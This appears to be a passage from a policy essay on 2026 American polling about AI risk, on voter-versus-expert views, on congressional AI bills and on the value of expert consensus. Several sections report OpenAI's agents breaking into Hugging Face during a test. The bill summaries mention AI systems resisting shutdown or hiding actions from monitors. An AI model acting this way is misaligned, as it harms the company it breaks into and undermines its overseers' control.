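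One person could easily give all three kinds of answer. Suppose Helen thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She might call that a moderate risk in the Politico poll and tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. She probably wouldn't call it a high risk. She would then be counted in the 63% and the 73% but not the 33%, without having changed her mind.

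More people worry about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. National security officials also named misuse by adversaries as a leading concern.

### What people want done

Support for slowing AI depends on which choices a poll offers. Politico's respondents favoured pausing development over continuing it by 48% to 31%, and the rest didn't know. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac offered respondents four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow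 down.

Slowing down was therefore more popular than stopping when people could choose either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports another September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's question offered only a pause or continued development, so its 48% is a poor guide to how many people want a slowdown. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a more direct question from the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation. Of 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly.

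Support for regulation is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Only 12% of all respondents wanted less.

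These questions leave out most of what makes legislation difficult. Quinnipiac's respondents did not have to decide who would write the standards, which companies the standards would cover, or what should happen to a company that failed to meet them. Reuters/Ipsos asked about one tradeoff, between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety. But few people would say they want AI developed irresponsibly, so this wording may have made the choice too easy. It would be harder to choose between, say, an 18-month delay for a new American model and a Chinese company releasing an equally powerful one first.

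People can also want a law without caring much about it. Navigator found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. Likely Democratic primary voters may feel more strongly. Between 26 October and 3 November, Hart Research surveyed 3,011 of them in six states with early primaries. 88% wanted presidential candidates to promise a comprehensive AI law in their first year, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's report *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야*. A group that supports AI regulation hosted the event where the results were shared. Voters who want this promise might also still support a candidate who refused to make it.

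### How wording changes the answer

Several polls in spring 2023 asked Americans about AI and extinction in different ways, which makes it easier to see how wording affects the answers. The think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults on 14 April. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) compares the results with those of a recent YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, just after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement.

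| View of AI, spring 2023 | Share of US adults | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% | Rethink Priorities, June |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities, April |
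| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities, April |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities, April |
| AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities, April |

An advocate of strict regulation could accurately quote the top row, and an opponent the bottom one. The bottom figure is low partly because people could name only one cause, and 42% named nuclear war. Elsey and Moss point out that concern is also ambiguous, because it could mean that extinction seems likely, that it would be dreadful, or that the respondent feels anxious about it. They therefore asked separately about daily worry and found that AI was not on most people's minds.

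Including a time limit in the question seems to lower the percentages a good deal. YouGov didn't include one, so its respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. But the two pollsters also offered different answer choices, and "somewhat likely" may sound weaker than "moderately likely", so the time limit may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 22%.

The way a poll describes AI can affect the answers as much as the question does. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later Elsey and Moss found that 48% expected this. They suggest that Monmouth's phrase may have made people imagine a hostile machine, but their own survey also offered more answer options, which may account for some of the difference.

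Asking for an exact probability creates other problems. In June 2023, Americans' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the typical American's view. As in the surveys of AI researchers, a minority with very high estimates pulls up the mean.

### Voters compared with experts

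American voters rate the dangers of AI higher than AI experts do. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from privacy violations to the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings on both scales, and considered existential risks in particular more likely. Voters also wanted AI to develop more slowly.

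Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but far more damaging. More than half of each group wanted international bodies or non-governmental organisations to manage the risks.

The expert sample is a serious weakness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and got 120 participants, a response rate of 1.5%, much lower than in the AI Impacts surveys. Opinion among both experts and voters may also have changed since 2024. But the larger surveys of 2023 also found the public more pessimistic than researchers. The median American gave a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The researchers' question covered more outcomes, which should have raised their answers, so the gap is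 probably real.

A rough comparison from autumn 2026 suggests that voters still want more caution than researchers do. In late September, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop or slow AI development, compared with somewhat more than half of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll in early October. The size of the difference means little because the sample of researchers was so small and loosely chosen.

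The public worries more than the typical expert does. This may be because voters follow the experts they hear from, who are unusually worried. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% made headlines around the world, but an estimate of 0.1% would have been much less newsworthy. Voters may also draw on films, distrust of technology companies or their own experience with chatbots. And they may be closer to the truth than the experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their data can't show whether voters are alarmist or experts complacent.

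Experts could still influence the public despite this gap. Suppose the residents of a river town put the chance of a serious flood next year at 30%, and the town's engineers put it at 10%. The engineers then find a crack in the dam and raise their estimate to 20%. The residents read about it and raise theirs to 40%. The engineers' discovery made the residents more worried, even though the two groups disagreed throughout.

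To find out whether the public follows AI experts, pollsters would have to ask people repeatedly how serious they think the danger is and what share of experts they believe consider it serious. That estimate of expert opinion is called perceived consensus, and it is the first step in the gateway belief model. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question about the public. The median respondent guessed that 13% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, and the actual share was 9%. Americans may judge expert opinion less accurately, because they rarely meet AI researchers.

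### Trust in AI companies

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust in them at all and 29% not much, while 3% trusted them a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better and 21% the Republicans. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

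Trust is also related to the laws people support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw greater risks from AI were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support such restrictions. Because this was a single survey, it can't show, for example, whether distrust of AI companies leads people to want regulation or whether people distrust the companies because they already fear AI.

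Distrust of the companies may lead some voters to dismiss their employees' warnings as marketing. Others may reason that a company has every motive to call its products safe, so employees who warn about them must be frightened. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had kept up with reports that leading AI developers wanted to slow down. The warnings clearly reached a large audience, though some of those people may not have believed them.

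### Whether expert warnings caused the rise in 2026

Much of Americans' worry about AI predates the September warnings, so those warnings can't be the main reason for it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in late June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Pew interviewed its 3,488 respondents before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's researchers spoke out. In April, Chapman University included AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time. Harm to politics from AI ranked third and harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report.

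Worry about AI among adults under 30 has grown faster since 2024. The share who were more concerned than excited was 31% in 2021, 39% in 2024 (Beril 2026, *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI*), 47% in 2025 (Tynes, *Pew*) and 55% by June 2026. The September warnings came too late to explain this acceleration, but fears about work may have contributed. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

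Opinion hardly moved in September on the questions pollsters had asked before. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the two polls were of similar size, each has a margin of error of about three points and the difference between them has a margin of about four, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although the break-in and the warnings had both happened since then. Neither question mentions extinction, however, and voters could become much more afraid of it without changing their answers.

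The warnings also did not create support for a pause, since about half of Americans were already willing to support one more than three years before Coxon resigned. Elsey and Moss found 51% in favour and 25% against in April 2023, and the Politico poll of September 2026 found 48% and 31%. The questions differed too much to show that support has fallen.

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Experts' warnings alone can't easily explain the difference, since conservatives could hear them too. Liberals may trust scientists more. They may also have turned against AI because President Trump supports its rapid development and calls the warnings a hoax. Or their dislike of AI for other reasons may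 have made the warnings easier to believe. An Associated Press poll described by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025.

Party differences are smaller on some questions. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

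### What could separate the causes

The warnings coincided with several other developments that could have made people worry about AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen to 71%, from 64% in 2024. The ABC poll found that two-thirds opposed building new data centres and 72% opposed one in their own community. An election campaign was also under way. Each would probably have changed opinion at a different time or among different people.

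| Possible cause | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Researchers' warnings | Fear of extinction jumps in the second week of September, mostly among people who heard the warnings |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Fear of hacking and loss of control rises in July and August |
| Job fears | Worry rises gradually, and fastest among people whose work AI can do |
| Data-centre disputes | Worry rises fastest near existing or planned data centres |
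| Party politics | Democrats and Republicans move apart after their leaders take sides |

Polls a month apart can't distinguish these patterns well. A better source would be a large survey that happened to be under way when Coxon's resignation became news. Suppose 30% of people interviewed in the two days before the news saw a high risk of extinction, and 38% in the two days after. Job fears and data centres change too slowly to explain a jump like that. But politicians' reactions to the warnings might have caused part of it, and only an experiment that showed the warnings to randomly chosen people could isolate the effect of the warnings themselves.

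Two Rethink Priorities polls from 2023 allow a crude comparison of public worry before and after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Between mid-April and early June, the share of people who never worried about AI in daily life fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. The statement therefore had little immediate effect on daily worry, although the second poll began only three days after it appeared and many people may not yet have heard of it.

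A pollster could also interview the same people in August and again in late September, and compare those who had followed the warnings with those who hadn't. People who follow AI news were probably more worried already, but the August answers would show that. If fear of extinction then rose by ten points among those who had followed the warnings and by two among everyone else, the warnings would be a likely cause. The case would be stronger if the first group's worries about jobs and electricity bills had not also risen.

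Polls from other countries can help rule out purely American causes. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings in September, and British voters had no midterm elections to inflame the issue. In a November online survey of 1,800 Russian adults, reported by Komsomolskaya Pravda, 59% considered fears that AI could escape human control justified and 31% considered them exaggerated. The oldest Russians were the most likely to call the fears justified, whereas in the ABC poll the youngest Americans were the most likely to call AI bad for society. People evidently can worry about AI without American election campaigns or data centres nearby. But a single poll can't show whether Russians had become more worried, and they may also have read about Hugging Face and the researchers' warnings.

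## How public opinion reaches the law

Large majorities of Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they wanted stricter rules for AI, yet Congress left for the election campaign without passing any. A federal law needs more than public support. Voters also have to care enough about the issue to reward or punish politicians for it, party leaders and committee chairs have to make time for it, and someone has to write a bill that gets past everyone with the power to stop it.

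### When legislatures follow opinion

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). In his model, people demand more of a policy when the government provides less than they want, and the demand falls as the government catches up. Applied to AI:

demand for more regulation = regulation wanted − regulation in place

Suppose voters want regulation at 7 on a ten-point scale and the current level is 2, so their demand for more is 5. If Congress passes a law that raises regulation to 5, that demand falls to 2, though voters fear AI as much as before. An alarming incident might then raise the level they want to 9 and their demand for more to 4.

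Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending. If it holds for AI, a weak law could reduce public pressure on Congress long before AI safety specialists thought the danger was under control. But the pattern depends on people noticing what the government does, and few voters will know whether a new statute requires audits of OpenAI.

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed earlier research and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had studied. The effect was stronger on issues voters cared about. Researchers mostly study such issues, however, so the average effect across all legislation is probably lower.

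*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with the views of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups. After accounting for the other two groups, it found that middle-income Americans had almost no independent influence on policy.

The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%, which is weak evidence of rule by the rich. But this criticism does not undermine Gilens and Page's finding that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

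That second result fits AI in September 2026 better than the first. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed a slower pace of development. Congress did nothing, even though these leaders, who are among the richest people in the industry, agreed with most voters that AI should slow down.

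### Why Congress passed nothing in September

The House had one working week left before the election. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills get a vote, said that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. President Trump called the danger a hoax. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Senator Rick Scott listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had a critical mass of support and that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

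Committees had already slowed the most ambitious proposal. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on subjects ranging from frontier models to teacher training. They split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight committees, any of which could have delayed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that several parts got through the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The part on frontier safety was still waiting for a hearing in another committee.

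Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote, which it can do if no senator objects. The bill would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Rand Paul objected to the kill switch bill, which was enough to stop it, according to a blog post by Mark (2026), *AI kill switch bill is dead*.

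Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Similarly, the political scientist John Kingdon observed in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem that will make others want it. The House kill switch bill may be an example. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the text has a drafting date of 13 July. Unless the sponsors knew about the break-in before the public did, it helped them promote a bill they had already drafted.

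### What voters said in November

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Many reports after the election quoted the combined figure, 56%.

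These voters may have had very different concerns. Someone in Ohio whose electricity bill had risen and someone in Boston who had read Jacob Coxon's warning could both have called "AI and data centers" a major factor. Voters could also name several major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports another exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Before the election, Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter AI rules, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important driver of the vote against Republicans.

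It is harder to tell how many votes the issue changed. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, reports that in their August poll of 1,000 adults, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already preferred a Democratic candidate may have adopted that candidate's dislike of data centres. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

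AI probably added to a Democratic victory that would have happened anyway, though it may have decided some close races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Politicians can also respond to public opinion before an election to improve their chances of winning. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to become the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an advocacy group found the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost the election to a Democrat who called the policy a pause "in name only".

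### Three bills and whom they would cover

By early December Congress had three prominent proposals on frontier AI, which differed in both content and scope.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who or what it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down, and incident reports | Companies with costly models and at least $500 million in revenue from them | In a House committee |
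| FRONTIER Act | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports | Developers of very large models, with more duties for bigger companies | In committee, with a revision under way |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Systems that meet the bill's definitions | Introduced, with no vote |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to a company only if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up with a very powerful model but only $100 million in sales would not be covered.

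Under the bill, covered companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems, and would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning about them. Incidents would include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

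The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Government lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's computers are no longer in one. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

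The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a company's size. All of these developers would have to publish information about a new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. For companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would continuously assess whether their precautions are good enough.

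To judge that, the organisation would have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, including how probable they are. Auditors would therefore have to make estimates on which AI researchers disagree enormously. They would not need a view on extinction, however, because the bill's threshold for a catastrophe is as low as the one in California's SB 53.

The two bills also differ in when the government could step in. The Kill Switch Act would allow this only after a covered incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The difference matters most for extinction, because nobody would be left to order a shutdown afterwards, although a smaller incident beforehand might give a useful warning.

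Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that their bill's criteria include the abilities to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing systems, since OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. The ban would be much narrower if a system had to meet all of them.

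### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act's most contested clause would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Lawyers call this preemption, and it can make federal law either a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required companies to report a dangerous incident within 15 days, and Illinois required them to report it within three. A federal ceiling would stop Illinois from requiring faster reports. A floor would let Illinois keep its three-day rule but would override a state law that allowed 30 days.

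Supporters of a ceiling say companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, warned that a "patchwork" of state laws could cause the US to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to limiting the states' power to regulate. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that states had acted on technology while Congress stalled.

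Earlier attempts in Congress to restrict state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An attempt to restrict them through the annual defence bill also failed. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the order.

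On 19 November 2026 Trahan's office described a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, which the earlier version would have barred. This should win over Democrats such as Lieu, who has said he would reject such a bar. But the bill may lose its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Preemption of state law is one of the main things Democrats can offer Republicans in return for strict federal rules, and without it they may struggle to find the Republican votes they still need.

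### The votes a bill still needs

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will then be able to pass a bill in the House on their own, but they will need Republican support to make it law.

| Step | Votes needed if all vote | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
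| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Three House seats were undecided in this count, so the number of House Republicans needed could fall to 28. A veto override requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so absences would lower the number of votes needed.

Winning the votes of four Republican senators seems possible. Kennedy and Josh Hawley have both proposed AI safety bills, though neither has promised to vote for a Democratic one. Finding eleven who would defy a president of their own party is much harder. Wiblin thinks the current level of concern won't produce enough votes to override a veto unless Democrats weaken the rules until they achieve little.

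Congress could still act without a two-thirds majority. Lawmakers could attach AI rules to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. They could call company executives to testify under oath, which requires no new law. Trump might also sign a modest bill if it gave him something he wanted.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI in December found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. The House had left Lieu's bill in committee, but House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, so he will help set the chamber's agenda.

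### Which worry the laws answer

Voters who explained why they opposed data centres rarely mentioned anything like extinction. In the August survey reported by Talking Points Memo, 28% of respondents cited the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them may have had catastrophe in mind. In Ohio, people talked about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

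Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees data centres as a symbol of wider fears, including losing one's job to AI. CBS found some support for this, since people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. But that pattern fits fear of unemployment at least as well as fear of extinction.

Voters acted on these concerns through local ballot measures. In ten states, they considered 41 measures on data centres and backed new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban centres above 25 megawatts. This is the most direct route from opinion to law, because voters write the rule themselves and no president can veto it. But a company that can't build in Trenton can train the same model elsewhere. Enough local bans might slow frontier AI by making computing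 power scarcer, though many already approved projects can go ahead.

Congress also moved faster on electricity than on frontier safety. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change infrastructure permitting and direct a federal regulator to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. That is more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto. But it was only a procedural vote, and both parties had other reasons to support the bill, which dated from September, so the election may not explain the result. Crowell & Moring's list of proposals on jobs includes a retraining fund and a commission to study the economy.

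The frontier bills mostly address the concerns of AI researchers and safety specialists about catastrophe and loss of control, but public anger about data centres could still help them pass. An Ohioan who voted for Brown because of her electricity bill also helped elect a Senate more open to the FRONTIER Act. Expert advice could then become law with the help of voters who had never heard it. This would not be mediation in the sense used here, because the experts would not have caused the public opinion that changed the Senate.

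The same gap between voters and experts could make the frontier bills less likely to pass. Legislators who lower electricity costs may satisfy most of the voters who were angry about AI, and then feel little pressure to require audits. The White House's framework for AI legislation, published in March, calls for protection from rising electricity costs, so a compromise on that point would be easier to reach than one on superintelligence.

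### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois was able to regulate frontier AI without a voter revolt. Its law, SB 315, was already a target of the federal preemption clause in July, so the warnings in September and the election in November can't explain it. A bill there needs 60 of 118 votes in the House and 30 of 59 in the Senate, and Democrats held both chambers and the governorship. When fewer people can block a bill, its sponsors can pass it without making the issue a leading concern for voters.

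More states may now follow, since Democrats gained full control of six in November. This makes the dispute over preemption more important. A federal ceiling could block state legislation, which is how frontier AI rules have so far become law in the United States.

Voters had even less influence on the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal of April 2021 contained no specific rules for such models. National governments and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves. The three countries had almost half of the EU's population, but at least four countries are needed to block a law of this kind. Negotiators agreed on binding rules the following month, half a year before the next European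 election.

Those rules have applied since August 2025. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", a threshold one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of a code of practice that explains how companies can comply, and the code lists loss of control as one of the risks they must consider. Experts helped decide what the rules mean in practice after legislators had passed the law, when few voters were paying attention.

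## How far expert agreement is good evidence

A legislator who can't judge the arguments about AI extinction risk herself can still count how many experts accept them. Agreement can be evidence because people who think independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered judges voting on a yes-or-no question, each of them right more often than wrong, whose errors are independent. He showed that a majority of such judges is more likely to be right than a single judge, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

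Take 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, summing over k = 6 to 11

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges from 11. The group is right about 75% of the time, and a group of 101 such judges about 98%.

A majority is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Counting experts therefore helps only if there is some reason to think they do better than chance on the question.

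### When experts share their sources

Condorcet's result also depends on independence. If 11 doctors diagnose a patient from the same mislabelled X-ray, their unanimous verdict is worth no more than one doctor's. Experts usually share some of their sources but not all of them. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when everyone makes the same error. If every pair of experts has the same correlation, the average of *n* estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

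effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

AI Impacts analysed responses from 1,580 researchers in its latest survey. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, their answers carry about as much information as those of 10 independent researchers. The equivalent number is 94 if the correlation is 0.01, and 2 if it is 0.5. Surveying more researchers would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 10, however many researchers respond.

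Nobody knows the true correlation for AI researchers. The spread of their answers doesn't reveal it, since an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together. There is reason to think it is well above zero. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess of 5% could become a community's moderate position, because others start from that number or defer to its author. If the first guess had been 0.1%, the community might have settled on that instead.

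### Why a probability is not a verdict

Condorcet's theorem applies to yes-or-no answers that each have some chance of being right, such as 60%. It doesn't apply to a researcher's estimate that extinction has a 10% chance, which could be exactly right even if humanity survives. It is more useful to ask how far her estimate is from the one that the best available evidence would support. Averaging many estimates cancels the errors that differ from person to person, but if everyone is five points too high, the average will also be five points too high.

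Probabilities also combine differently from votes, because two experts who give the same estimate may together have evidence for a higher one. Suppose that two researchers, Priya and Tomas, both start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Priya's experiments on AI systems raise her estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which multiplies the odds by 11. Tomas studies how companies respond to accidents, and his findings also raise his estimate to 10%. Someone who knew both findings and had reason to treat them as independent should multiply the original odds by 11 twice, which gives 121 to 99, or 55%. But if Priya and Tomas had both reached 10% by reading the same paper, the right answer would still be 10%. A survey that reports only their estimates doesn't show which case applies.

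A pollster can turn the probability into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the chance of extinction is at least 1%. Condorcet's reasoning fits this question better, and AI researchers agree more on it than on the exact figure. But no one can check their answers, so it is unclear whether they do better than chance.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

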